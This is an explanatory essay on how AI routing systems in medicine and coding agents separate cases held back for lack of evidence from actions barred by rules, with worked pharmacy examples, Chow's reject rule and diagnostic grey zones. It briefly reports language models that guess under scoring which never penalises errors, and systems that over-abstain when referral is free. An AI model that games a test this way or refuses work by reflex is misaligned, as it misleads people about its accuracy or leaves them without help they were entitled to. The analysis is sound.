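# Separating "unknown" from "forbidden" in AI systems that route decisions

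## Not knowing and not being allowed

A routing system decides whether a case goes through, goes to a person, goes back for more information, or stops. Hospitals run such systems on drug orders and medical images, and software companies run them on the actions of AI agents. A case is unknown if the system holds it back because it lacks the evidence or the competence to judge it. An action is forbidden if a rule bars it, however well the system understands the case. In medicine, a doctor can't get an answer from a blurred scan, but knows not to give a treatment when the patient has a contraindication, which is a condition that rules that treatment out.

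Many routing systems combine the two reasons into one confidence score, which is meant to measure how sure the system is. The designer picks a threshold, and the system routes cases that score above it one way and cases that score below it another.

### Three routing systems at work

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can prevent blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye screening. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR, the first AI that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. If the photographs are good enough, the software reports either more than mild disease, in which case the patient is referred to an eye specialist, or a negative result, in which case the patient is screened again in 12 months (Retinal Physician,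 *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*). A separate algorithm checks the photographs first and returns "insufficient image quality" if they fall short. Staff then try again, using drops to widen the pupil if necessary. In the trial, 33 of 852 participants still had no result at the end. Ten of those 33 had the disease, about the same share as among the people the software could assess, so it would have been a mistake to treat a missing result as a sign that someone was healthy.

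Sensitivity and specificity measure how accurate a test's definite answers are. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the test calls positive, and specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it calls negative. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, tested a different eye-screening program in ten Danish general practices. The program flagged 14 of the 19 images in which specialists saw disease, a sensitivity of 73.7%, and cleared 286 of the 317 without disease, a specificity of 90.2%. It counts red spots on the retina and reports green for none, yellow for a few, red for more than three, and grey for an image too poor to use. It never reported grey, although two human quality controllers judged 18.6% of the images ungradable.

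Hospital order checkers work mostly from rules. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai that flagged 123,914 of about 2.56 million prescriptions in 2024. The system checks each prescription against its rules and doesn't use probabilities. Prescriptions that comply go straight to dispensing. When a prescription breaks a rule, that rule determines which of three responses follows. A reminder only notifies the physician. A warning requires the physician to revise the prescription or write down a reason for keeping it, which a pharmacist reviews if one is online. At the mandatory level, the system blocks the prescription until the physician revises it.

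American hospitals increasingly let software release some drug orders without a pharmacist's review. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *A ‘catch-22’ in hospital drug autoverification*, 51.6% of hospitals reported using such a tool in 2016 and 73.4% in 2023. Whether an order needs review often depends on the category of drug. At VUMC, the Vanderbilt University hospital in Nashville, the rules always release imaging contrast agents and hold systemic antibiotics for adult inpatients.

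The third case is a coding agent, an AI program that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's documentation for one such agent, Claude Code, describes three kinds of rule: an allow rule lets a command run, an ask rule requires the user's approval, and a deny rule blocks the command. In the default manual mode, the program also requests approval when it cannot fully parse a command, even if the command looks like a harmless one that only reads files. Commands longer than 10,000 characters always trigger a request because they are too long for the program to analyse. The user may therefore see the same kind of prompt because somebody wrote a rule requiring it or because the analysis failed.

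### Orders A, B and C

A similar, invented system is an AI in a hospital pharmacy that checks prescription orders and then fills them, refers them to a pharmacist, or blocks them. It gives each order one confidence score, the estimated chance that filling the order as written will harm the patient. It fills orders that score below 5%, blocks those above 60%, and refers the rest. One morning it receives three orders.

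| Order | Patient's record | Prescriber | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Complete | Authorised | 30% |
| B | Kidney test missing | Authorised | 30% |
| C | Complete | No authority to order this drug | 2% |

Order A is for a drug with a well-documented danger to this kind of patient. The score is 30% because about 30 in 100 such patients come to harm. Every relevant test is already in the record, so searching it further will not change the score. The pharmacist and the prescriber have to judge whether the benefit justifies the risk. They may choose another drug or a lower dose, or go ahead because this patient has no better options left.

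Order B is for a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys, so a dose that suits one patient can build up to a dangerous level in another. Kidney function is among the things a pharmacist ordinarily checks before releasing an order, along with age, weight, allergies and other medicines, as *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* explains in its comparison of American and Finnish hospitals. For this patient nobody has measured it. Suppose that 60% of comparable patients have healthy kidneys and run a 2% risk, while the other 40% have impaired kidneys and run a 72% risk. The average is

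0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 72% = 1.2% + 28.8% = 30%.

The patient's 30% score is a weighted average of two possibilities that a blood test would distinguish. After the test, the score will be either 2%, and the system will fill the order, or 72%, and the system will block it. The next step is therefore to run the test, provided it is worth the cost and delay.

The shared score of 30% is correct for both orders. A score is well calibrated when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so about 30% of all orders scored 30% should turn out to do harm. Orders like A meet this standard, and so do orders like B, since among 100 such patients about 29 of the 40 with impaired kidneys and one of the other 60 would come to harm, or about 30 in total. An auditor who looked only at scores and outcomes would find the system accurate on both kinds of order and could not tell them apart.

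The difference between orders A and B depends on which tests exist. If a new blood test identified the 30 patients in 100 whom drug A harms, order A would become like order B, with a test still to run. A "known risk" is one known as precisely as the obtainable evidence allows.

The pharmacy is not allowed to fill order C because the prescriber has no authority to order the drug. The order otherwise looks the safest of the three. The patient has taken the drug before without trouble, the dose is ordinary, and the record is complete. Based on its score alone, the system would fill it immediately. Neither another review of the patient nor a score of zero would authorize the order. It has to go to a colleague who has the authority, and who may then write the same prescription.

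### What resolves an unknown and what lifts a prohibition

More information can settle an unknown. It may come from a repeated photograph, a laboratory result, a question to the patient, or a specialist who has seen similar cases. Nobody has to give permission. When the kidney result for order B arrives, the reason for holding the order is gone.

A prohibition can stop applying when someone with the necessary authority permits the action, the facts the rule depends on change, or the people responsible for the rule rewrite it. For example, order C can go ahead once an authorised colleague signs it, and a rule that bars a drug during pregnancy no longer applies after the birth.

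A pilot in Utah shows how little an AI's authority to act depends on evidence of its accuracy. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew some existing prescriptions through Doctronic's AI. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law did not allow an AI program to handle prescriptions, and that Utah officials waived the requirements. The waiver, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), permits the AI to authorise renewals for 12 months and commits the state's licensing division to forgo enforcement for that period. Either the office or the company may end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The company would then lose its protection, and the law would bar the AI from renewing prescriptions even though its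 accuracy had not changed.

The agreement also contains both kinds of hold. The pilot excludes controlled substances (drugs legally restricted because of their potential for abuse), even when the patient's medical history raises no concerns. Requests with conflicting information go to a physician. For example, if a national prescription database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician has to work out which one is right.

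Changing a rule can add prohibitions as easily as remove them. In April 2024, pharmacists at the Shanghai hospital revised the dosage rules on a common nasal spray for children aged 3 to 11. Tang and colleagues found that the system had been flagging two to four prescriptions a month for a wrong dose of the spray, but flagged 3,022 in May. Hospitals may have a formal process for changing rules. *Evaluation of the implementation effect of pre-audit of inpatient medical orders* describes one in which pharmacists, after consulting the relevant laws and regulations, can apply to amend a rule that clinical departments find unsuitable for daily work.

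It also matters who has the authority to allow an action. The University of Vermont tells staff in its Claude Code guidance that users cannot undo a deny rule set centrally by the organisation. A user who fully understands a command, and is right that it would do no damage, still has to go to whoever controls the setting.

Evidence influences prohibitions indirectly. Results from the Utah pilot may persuade the legislature or the medical board to permanently allow AI programs to renew prescriptions, and Doctronic's proposal presents the pilot to the board as a chance to learn and to write suitable policies. But the rule stays in force until someone with the power to change it acts on the results.

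### Abstention, refusal and referral

Abstention means declining to answer because the system does not know, as the eye-screening AI does when it reports insufficient image quality. Refusal means declining to answer or act because a rule forbids it, as the coding agent does when it blocks a command under a deny rule.

Published work often uses the words more loosely. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on language models, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. This covers cases where the model lacks the knowledge, nobody could answer the question, or the request would compromise safety or privacy. In much of the work surveyed, the model abstains in the narrow sense, when its estimated confidence in a response falls below a threshold. Medical writers call a test result inconclusive if it is neither positive nor negative, whatever the cause.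 *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results* (1987) names three kinds in its title.

An AI system may refer a case to a person because it is unsure what to decide or because it is not allowed to decide. The Utah pilot has examples of both. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) requires the AI to pass a case to a physician when it falls outside established guidelines, is clinically complex or involves conflicting information. *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) explains that physicians also had to review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything went to a pharmacy, however simple the request. American hospitals work under a similar rule. *Medication Dispensing*, guidance from the hospital accreditor the Joint Commission, requires a pharmacist to review all medication orders, with limited exceptions, and rules out a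 blanket practice of letting software verify selected drugs. A pharmacist who finds an order in the queue cannot tell from that alone whether the software was unsure about it or a rule required a human decision.

### Cases that are both, and rules that may or may not apply

A case can be both unknown and forbidden. Suppose the prescriber from order C had written order B. Even if the kidney test brought the score down to 2%, the pharmacy could not fill the order without an authorised colleague's signature. If the colleague signed before the test was done, the pharmacy still would not know whether the dose was safe. Each problem has to be resolved separately, possibly by different people on different days.

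Whether a rule applies can also be unknown. Suppose the hospital bars drug B for anyone whose kidney function is below a certain level. Without the missing test, we don't know how dangerous the drug is for this patient or whether the hospital permits it. Evidence can settle the second question because the rule depends on a fact. If the result shows that the rule applies, further evidence that the drug is safe for this patient will not lift it. Sometimes the rule's wording is unclear instead. Utah's grounds for calling in a physician include "clinical complexity", which has no precise boundary. A laboratory result can't supply one, so someone responsible for the rule has to say what the term covers.

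A system may also fail to notice that such a question exists. Some medicines on the Utah list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require blood tests for safe use. The AI asks patients whether they have had the appropriate tests, but the public materials do not show that it can see the results. Researchers wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic, that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." If a patient's abnormal thyroid result never reaches the software, a rule that sends every abnormal result to a physician will not be triggered, and the renewal can go through as though the result were normal.

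## Deciding whether one score is enough

There is a serious argument for giving every case a single score. If each possible outcome has a loss assigned to it and the system's probabilities are well calibrated, the system can calculate each action's expected loss by multiplying the loss of every outcome by its probability and adding the results. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. On this view, a label such as "unknown" or "forbidden" matters only if it changes a loss or a probability, and the sum already includes any such change.

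### Expected cost and Chow's rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the method with a doctor who has three drugs for a skin complaint. The first will relieve the complaint without curing it. Of the other two, one will cure it and one will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, each of the two uncertain drugs has an expected value of 0. The doctor should therefore prescribe the first drug, even though one of the others would certainly be better.

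The same reasoning tells a machine when to decline to answer. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, trace most of the work on this question to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0, and a referral to a person d. If the likeliest class has probability p, naming that class has an expected cost of 1 − p. A referral costs d whatever the case. The system should therefore refer when d is less than 1 − p, or

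p < 1 − d.

Under Chow's rule, if a referral is a fifth as bad as an error (d = 0.2), the system answers only when it is at least 80% sure. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) notes that with two classes, a referral at least half as bad as an error is never worth making, because the likelier class always has a probability of at least one half. The rule also doesn't require exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that at d = 0.2, the system gives the same answer whether the probability is 88% or 96%.

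*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to language models and proposes telling a model the penalty for an error. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −3, answering raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, which is Chow's rule with d = 0.25. Most tests give both abstentions and errors zero, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. On one test of factual questions, o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

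Some experimental evidence also favours the simple approach. *CATWAY* (2026), a study of three-way decisions by robots, compared several decision rules that used the same confidence estimate. On the calibration data, none of them beat minimising expected cost. A rule that capped risk did equally well, with an average cost of 0.252, while two more elaborate rules averaged 0.326 and 0.348. The comparison favoured cost minimisation because the study judged the rules by the same cost that this rule minimises. Still, improving the confidence estimate helped more than changing the rule, which suggests that a designer with limited time should work on the score.

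The argument depends heavily on the probabilities being right. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) derives Chow's rule for an AI that queries medical databases and calibrates the probabilities before applying it, because the rule is optimal only when they are accurate. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) studied software that decides on its own above a threshold and is supposed to guarantee a certain accuracy on those cases. When they picked the threshold that looked accurate enough on a sample, accuracy fell below the guaranteed level in 147 of 190 evaluations. A method with a built-in safety margin met the guarantee in all 190. But a margin protects only cases like those in the sample. One model, calibrated in English to be right 95% of the time, reached that accuracy in 8 of 51 other language settings. Separate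 categories would not solve this problem, because a system would still need a threshold for calling a case unknown.

Now put prices on the pharmacy's mistakes. Let filling a harmful order cost 100 and blocking a safe one 20, and leave the pharmacist out for the moment. At a 30% risk of harm, the expected costs are

filling: 0.30 × 100 = 30

blocking: 0.70 × 20 = 14.

The system blocks order A, whose danger is well documented, and order B, whose kidney test is missing. It blocks any order with a risk above one in six, the point at which blocking and allowing the order have equal expected harm.

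If orders can again be referred to the pharmacist, at a cost of 5 per referral, the system should fill orders below 5%, block those above 75% and refer the rest. The pharmacy's actual cut-offs, 5% and 60%, imply a referral cost of 5 at the lower cut-off and 8 at the upper. There may be a reason for the difference, such as longer reviews for dangerous orders, but the designer should know it. With either pair of cut-offs, A and B both go to the pharmacist, and Chow's rule assigns the same cost to both referrals, although the system could have requested B's missing blood test itself.

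### What a test is worth

Suppose a test that adds a loss of 2 would show for certain whether order B will harm the patient. The system would then fill the order if it is safe and block it if it is not. The total loss on order B would fall from 14 to 2, so knowing that it is an unknown, and which test resolves it, is worth 12.

A real kidney test only shows whether the patient belongs to the 60% with healthy kidneys or the 40% with impaired ones.

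| Order B | Risk of harm | Cost of filling | Cost of blocking | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 30% | 30 | 14 | Block |
| Healthy kidneys | 2% | 2 | 19.6 | Fill |
| Impaired kidneys | 72% | 72 | 5.6 | Block |

After the test, the average cost of the better action is 0.60 × 2 + 0.40 × 5.6 = 3.44. The test adds 2, so the total is 5.44, which is 8.56 less than the cost of blocking the order straight away.

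In decision theory, the value of information is how much a decision is expected to improve by learning something first. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents calculate it before asking a user a question. The agent estimates how likely each reply is and how well it could act after each one, averages the results, and subtracts the value of acting now and a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result and stops when no result is positive. One experiment was a guessing game that mixed animals, worth 1 point, with medical diagnoses, worth 10. With a low penalty per question, the method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best version of a method that kept asking until its confidence passed a fixed threshold. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty. A fixed threshold doesn't account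 for the stakes, and *Act or Clarify?* (2026) likewise argues that uncertainty matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

The value disappears if no test exists, as with order A, or if the test costs too much. Even a perfect test for order B is worth at most 14, the whole expected cost of deciding without it, and the kidney test is worth at most 10.56. The cost of a test must include any harm from the delay. If the test takes up a person's time, it must also include the value of what that person could have been doing instead. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies this problem for several tasks that share one human.

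A cheap and accurate test can also be worthless. Suppose another test would divide patients like B's into two equal groups, with risks of 25% and 35%. Both figures are above one in six, so the system would block the order whatever the result. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a question has no positive value as information if the answer doesn't change what the system believes, what it is authorised to do, or the value of its later actions.

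A defender of the single score can answer that the pharmacy could add "run the test" to its list of actions and apply it to every order scored 30%, without knowing which ones are unknown. If half of those orders are like A and half like B, and the perfect test costs 2, testing them all costs an average of 9 per order (16 for A, where the test is wasted, and 2 for B). Blocking them all costs 14 per order, and testing only the B orders costs an average of 8. Making the test available therefore saves 5 per order, and labeling the unknown orders saves 1 more.

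This is a good answer when one cheap test suits every case. In a pharmacy, however, an order may lack a kidney result, a weight, an allergy history or a legible dose, and each gap has its own remedy. Running ten possible tests at 2 each would cost 20, more than the 14 at stake, so the system would go back to blocking everything. The label is then worth the full 12 for order B, provided it names what is missing. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) advises designers of AI agents that a message specifying what to supply is more useful than a general request for more information.

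A single score is not enough here because it is an average. The value of a test depends on how far apart the risks behind that average are and whether an obtainable result can separate them. Two orders with the same average can differ in both respects. Abstaining does not solve this by itself. Schuster (2025), in *Abstaining machine learning*, notes that an abstention can direct a person to cases that need more information. But a system that abstains on every order scored 30% does not distinguish order A from the others. Expected cost is still a sound way to choose between actions, but it requires more information than the score provides.

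### A prohibition as a very large cost

Order C has a 2% risk of harm and comes from a prescriber with no authority to order the drug. Based on risk alone, the expected loss is 2 for filling the order and 19.6 for blocking it, so the system fills it. The obvious fix is to add a penalty for breaking the rule. Any penalty above 17.6 gives blocking the lower expected loss, and a hospital that takes the rule seriously can set the penalty at 1,000 or 1,000,000.

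That works as long as the system is certain about who has authority, but often it isn't. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of AI agents in business settings, separates whether an action is authorised (yes or no) from what the evidence so far justifies ("allow", "deny" or "unknown"). Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the hospital's staff list is out of date and a listed prescriber has lost the authority to order a drug. If the penalty for a violation is 1,000, this adds 0.1 to the expected penalty for filling each order, and the decision stays the same. If the penalty is 1,000,000, it adds 100, and the system blocks every ordinary, safe order from a properly listed prescriber. As the penalty grows without limit, any non-zero chance of a violation eventually leads to a block.

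Philosophers know this as a problem for absolute moral rules. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) considers how someone who holds such a rule could treat an action that might break it. Forbidding any action that has some chance of breaking the rule would make almost everything wrong, since almost any act might, for example, break a forgotten promise. If the rule forbids only actions that are certain to break it, it almost never applies. The remaining option is to forbid actions whose probability of breaking the rule exceeds some threshold between these extremes.

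An infinite penalty also hides differences in risk that matter. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes a doctor choosing between three drugs that would all cure a fatal disease. The chance of a fatal reaction is 20% with one, 1% with another and one in a hundred million with the last. The doctor should obviously give the last. But infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so giving death an infinite penalty makes the three drugs equally bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a partial fix, in which the decision-maker compares the chances of a violation first and considers other consequences only to break ties. That rule would pick the right drug, but it would also have the pharmacy accept any amount of harm to patients to slightly reduce the chance of an unauthorised order.

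The better reply is to keep the penalty finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total, while killing an innocent person carries a penalty of 1,000. Killing someone for certain is then never permitted, however many people it would save, but a risk of up to 10% can be acceptable if enough lives depend on it. A hospital could do the same by setting the penalty for a violation above the largest benefit that any order can bring. If it sets the penalty lower, the system will sometimes knowingly break the rule because a patient urgently needs the drug. If the hospital wants an emergency exception, it should write one explicitly rather than let the size of the penalty create one by accident.

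A limit on the probability of a violation is easier to explain to staff. Critics usually object that the number is arbitrary, but a worse problem is that a limit on each order doesn't limit the combined risk. Suppose the pharmacy fills an order only if the chance of a violation is below 0.1%, and each of a day's 2,000 orders carries a chance of 0.05%. Every order passes, yet the pharmacy should expect one violation a day, and if the chances are independent, the probability of at least one is about 63%. Huemer concludes more generally that, with a threshold, two actions can each be permissible even though doing both is not. *Risk imposition by artificial agents* discusses whether designers should judge an artificial agent's choices one at a time or by the combined effect of all the choices that agents of its type make. If a routing system handles thousands of orders, the hospital plainly has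 to answer for their combined effect. Finite costs make that effect easier to assess because they add up across orders.

So a designer can, within limits, represent a prohibition as a cost and get the right orders blocked, but the score doesn't show why an order was blocked. With a violation cost of 1,000, filling order C has an expected cost of 1,002, so the system stops it, just as it stops an order with a 90% risk of harm. One of these orders needs a different drug and the other needs a signature, but nobody can tell that from the scores alone. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that search the web: a single confidence score may show that an answer is risky without preserving what the agent needs to choose the right remedy.

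A system that minimises expected cost could include "ask an authorised colleague" in its list of actions. At a cost of 3, for example, this would be the lowest-cost choice for order C, but a colleague's signature would not help with order B. To assign the right cost for each order, the system must record whether authority or evidence is missing. Merging everything into one score loses that information. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design that keeps it. The software denies a request that a fixed rule excludes, even when confidence is high, and asks a clarifying question when confidence is low.

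### What extra categories cost

Adding categories gives staff and software more to learn. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, needed a long rubric with eight scenarios just to label abstention consistently. An agent that lacks a critical detail, such as which patient an instruction refers to, gets credit if it asks or lists candidates, but not if it picks one silently or acts and adds a warning afterwards. A server error that stops the agent doesn't count as abstention either. Anyone who labels pharmacy orders by reason would need similar rules.

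Each category also needs its own checked cases. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that withholds some predictions because they are uncertain and others because they look discriminatory. It gives reviewers an explanation of the suspected discrimination, which a single score could not do. But the designers had to split their calibration data into predictions that looked fair and those that looked unfair, and set a separate threshold on each part. Getting enough checked cases for each part is hard when a category is rare. To guarantee 95% accuracy with 95% confidence, a designer needs at least 59 checked cases without an error, because 0.95 to the 59th power is just under 0.05. Making that guarantee separately for two categories takes at least 118 cases.

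People will also disagree about where a case belongs. *DiscernBench* (2026) includes a scenario close to order C. The chief pilot assigns a company pilot to a night passenger flight, but the pilot has not completed the night take-offs and landings required for that type of aircraft. The benchmark's official answer is that the pilot should refuse. When several AI agents discussed the case, two recommended refusal, one insisted on escalating it to a higher authority, and the group finally decided to escalate. All of them recognised the missing qualification but they disagreed about what should follow from it, as experienced pilots might well do.

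Some cases are hard to label as unknown or forbidden because a rule against access causes the lack of evidence. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) tests agents on questions they cannot fully answer because access rules hide some of the documents. In a hospital, privacy rules might keep the pharmacy's AI from reading psychiatric notes that list another drug when it checks an order. The order is then an unknown because the AI lacks evidence, but more searching won't help. Someone with access has to read the notes or give the AI permission to read them. The designer has to decide in advance whether to label such an order unknown, forbidden, or both.

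The label "unknown" is easy to overuse. Under Chow's rule, if a referral carries no penalty (d = 0), the system should refer every case in which it is less than 100% sure. Employees have a similar incentive if they can clear their desks by choosing "unknown" from a menu. The label already covers both conflicting evidence and cases unlike anything the system has learned from, and it can easily end up covering broken connections and vague policies as well. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) has agents state a category when they abstain, such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or a limit of authority, and treats a high rate of abstention as a sign of missing tools, gaps in the knowledge base, unclear policies or badly set limits. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) goes further and records whether a search found nothing, failed, or returned something out of date. A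 hospital that recorded this could see, for example, that half of its "unknown" orders occurred because a laboratory database was offline, and repair the database.

A precise reason helps dishonest people as well as honest ones. If the pharmacy tells someone with a forged prescription that the quantity exceeds the limit for that drug, the next forgery will stay under the limit. An unexplained "no" reveals less, although a persistent forger can still find the limit by trial and error. The hospital can reduce the problem by recording the exact reason for the pharmacist and giving the person at the counter a general one. But then honest patients also get less help, and they may not be able to correct a mistake they weren't told about.

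### A test for designers

To decide whether the distinction is worth these drawbacks, a designer can ask whether the two reasons for holding back a case lead to different next steps, involve different people, or give the person affected different rights of appeal.

For orders B and C, the answer is yes each time. Order B needs a blood test, which a nurse or laboratory can provide. The prescriber has no decision to appeal and just waits for the result. Order C needs an authorised colleague, and a prescriber who thinks the restriction is wrong has to take that up with whoever grants prescribing rights. One yes justifies recording the reason separately, if the benefit outweighs the work of maintaining the category.

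One score is enough when the reason for holding a decision back doesn't affect what happens next. For example, a dispensing cabinet might run unattended overnight. If it holds an order back for any reason, the drawer stays locked until a pharmacist reviews the order from the beginning in the morning, and a prescriber who objects can only phone that pharmacist. If the hospital later adds a night-shift doctor who can sign for colleagues, one score will no longer be enough, because the cabinet will need to show which orders lack only a signature.

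## How diagnostic medicine sorts results that are neither positive nor negative

To record why the system held a case back, a designer needs a list of reasons, each with its own next step. Doctors have had such a list for test results since the 1980s. According to the EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, a guide for researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests, as many as 40% of a test's results can be neither positive nor negative.

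### Uninterpretable, intermediate and indeterminate results

Simel and colleagues, in *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results*, distinguished three kinds of results that are neither positive nor negative. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, in *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (2013), quote Simel and colleagues' definitions and add clinical examples.

An uninterpretable result does not "meet the minimum criteria constituting an adequate test". For example, if a urine sample reaches the laboratory late, bacteria can overgrow it and make the culture result unreliable. The next step is to collect another sample.

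The other two definitions depend on the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times as common a result is among people with a disease as among people without it. If 60 in 100 people with the disease get a certain result, and 20 in 100 people without it do, the likelihood ratio is 3. A ratio above 1 is evidence for the disease, and one below 1 is evidence against it.

An intermediate result has a likelihood ratio between those of a negative and a positive result. For example, doctors measure a hormone called brain natriuretic peptide to check breathless patients for heart failure. In one set of cut-offs that Shinkins and colleagues list, a level below 167 nanograms per litre counts against heart failure, a level above 462 counts for it, and anything in between is inconclusive. A doctor can still use a level of 450 as weak evidence, alongside the patient's symptoms and history.

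An indeterminate result has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the doctor knows no more about whether the patient has the disease than before the test. In a blood test for iron deficiency described by Landsheer (2018) in *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results*, scores of 25 and 26 fall where the results of patients with and without the deficiency overlap most. A decision based on these scores is little better than chance, so the doctor needs a different test.

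Medical writers use "inconclusive", "indeterminate" and "intermediate" inconsistently. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, treat indeterminate results as a subset of intermediate ones. This makes sense because an indeterminate result has a likelihood ratio of 1, which normally lies between the ratios of a negative and a positive result. The EQUATOR guide calls every inconclusive result "indeterminate", even when a biopsy needle collected no cells.

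Shinkins and colleagues therefore proposed a simpler division. An inconclusive result is invalid if the test failed or nobody recorded a result, and valid if the test worked but the answer is not clearly positive or negative. Repeating the test can fix an invalid result but should not change a valid one, except through random measurement error or a real change in the patient.

The reason a test failed also matters. If a technician contaminates a sample, the failure has nothing to do with the patient's health. But calcium deposits on a heart valve can make an ultrasound image unreadable, and researchers have linked unreadable images to heavier, more calcified valves. In such a patient, the failure is evidence of disease, and a second ultrasound may fail for the same reason.

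### A likelihood ratio at work

The patient in order B still lacks a kidney test and has a 40% chance of impaired kidneys. Suppose a nurse can run a quick bedside test that is less accurate than the laboratory's.

To update the 40%, we first turn it into odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Then we multiply by the likelihood ratio:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

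The odds before the test are 0.40 / 0.60, or 2 to 3. If the result has a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds afterwards are 2 to 1, which is a 67% chance of impaired kidneys. The drug harms 72% of patients with impaired kidneys and 2% of the others, so the risk of harm is now

0.67 × 72% + 0.33 × 2% = 49%.

The table shows the same calculation for every result.

| Bedside result | Per 100 patients with impaired kidneys | Per 100 patients with healthy kidneys | Likelihood ratio | Chance of impaired kidneys | Risk of harm |
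|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 75 | 5 | 15 | 91% | 66% |
| Intermediate | 15 | 5 | 3 | 67% | 49% |
| Indeterminate | 5 | 5 | 1 | 40% | 30% |
| Negative | 5 | 85 | 0.06 | 4% | 4.6% |

The system blocks orders above 60% and fills those below 5%, so a positive or negative result is enough to decide an order. It refers the order to a pharmacist after either of the other two results.

The risk is 30% before anyone runs the test, and it stays at 30% if the nurse accidentally spoils the sample or if the test works but the result is indeterminate. If no one has run the test, someone should; if the sample was spoiled, the nurse should repeat the test; and if the result was indeterminate, the patient needs the laboratory test.

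### Two cut-offs in place of one

A test with a single cut-off turns every measurement into a yes or a no, even those very close to the cut-off. Coste and Pouchot proposed using two cut-offs in *A grey zone for quantitative diagnostic and screening tests* (2003). Results beyond one cut-off rule the disease out, results beyond the other rule it in, and those in between form a grey zone.

The doctor first estimates how common the disease is among the patients to be tested, then chooses how sure to be before ruling it in or out, and finally works out which likelihood ratios would give that certainty. Landsheer goes through Coste and Pouchot's example of iron deficiency, which about 10% of the patients had. Missing a case has severe consequences, so a patient whom the test clears should have at most a 0.1% chance of being deficient. Treatment has few side effects, so a 70% chance is enough to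 start it. The odds before the test are 1 to 9. To reach 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, a result needs a likelihood ratio of at least

(7/3) / (1/9) = 21.

To get down to 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999, it needs a ratio of at most

(1/999) / (1/9) = 0.009.

Few results were that decisive, and 88% of the patients fell in the grey zone. A doctor who wanted fewer inconclusive results would have to accept more errors. If a 2% chance of deficiency were low enough to clear a patient, a likelihood ratio of 0.18 would suffice.

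The cut-offs also depend on how common the condition is among the people tested. If only 1% of patients had the deficiency, a result would need a likelihood ratio of 231 to raise a patient's chance of having it to 70%. A hospital that copies cut-offs from another hospital, or from one of its own wards to another, may therefore get more errors than it expects.

Coste and Pouchot showed that the width of the zone depends on the distance between the average results of people with and without the disease, on how much the results vary, and on the error rates the doctor will accept. Suppose a marker averages 100 in healthy people and 140 in sick people, and both groups follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The doctor is willing to miss 5% of the sick and to raise a false alarm for 5% of the healthy. In a bell curve, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average,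 and another 5% lie as far above it. The lower cut-off is then 140 − 1.645s and the upper one is 100 + 1.645s, so the width of the grey zone is

3.29s − 40.

With a standard deviation of 15, the zone runs from about 115 to 125 and contains 10% of each group. With a standard deviation of 20, the two groups overlap more, so the zone runs from 107 to 133 and contains 31% of each group. Below a standard deviation of about 12, no zone is needed. Lower error limits also widen the zone. At a standard deviation of 15, allowing 1% of each error instead of 5% widens it from 9 points to 30.

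A wide grey zone can be worse than a few more mistakes if nobody has time to deal with the patients in it. Landsheer compared methods on a blood marker for carriers of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle disease, using data from 209 women. The grey zone method left 42% of them without an answer. An alternative that sets aside only the scores near the point where carriers and non-carriers are equally common left 20% without one. It classified more of the women correctly overall, but made more errors among those it classified.

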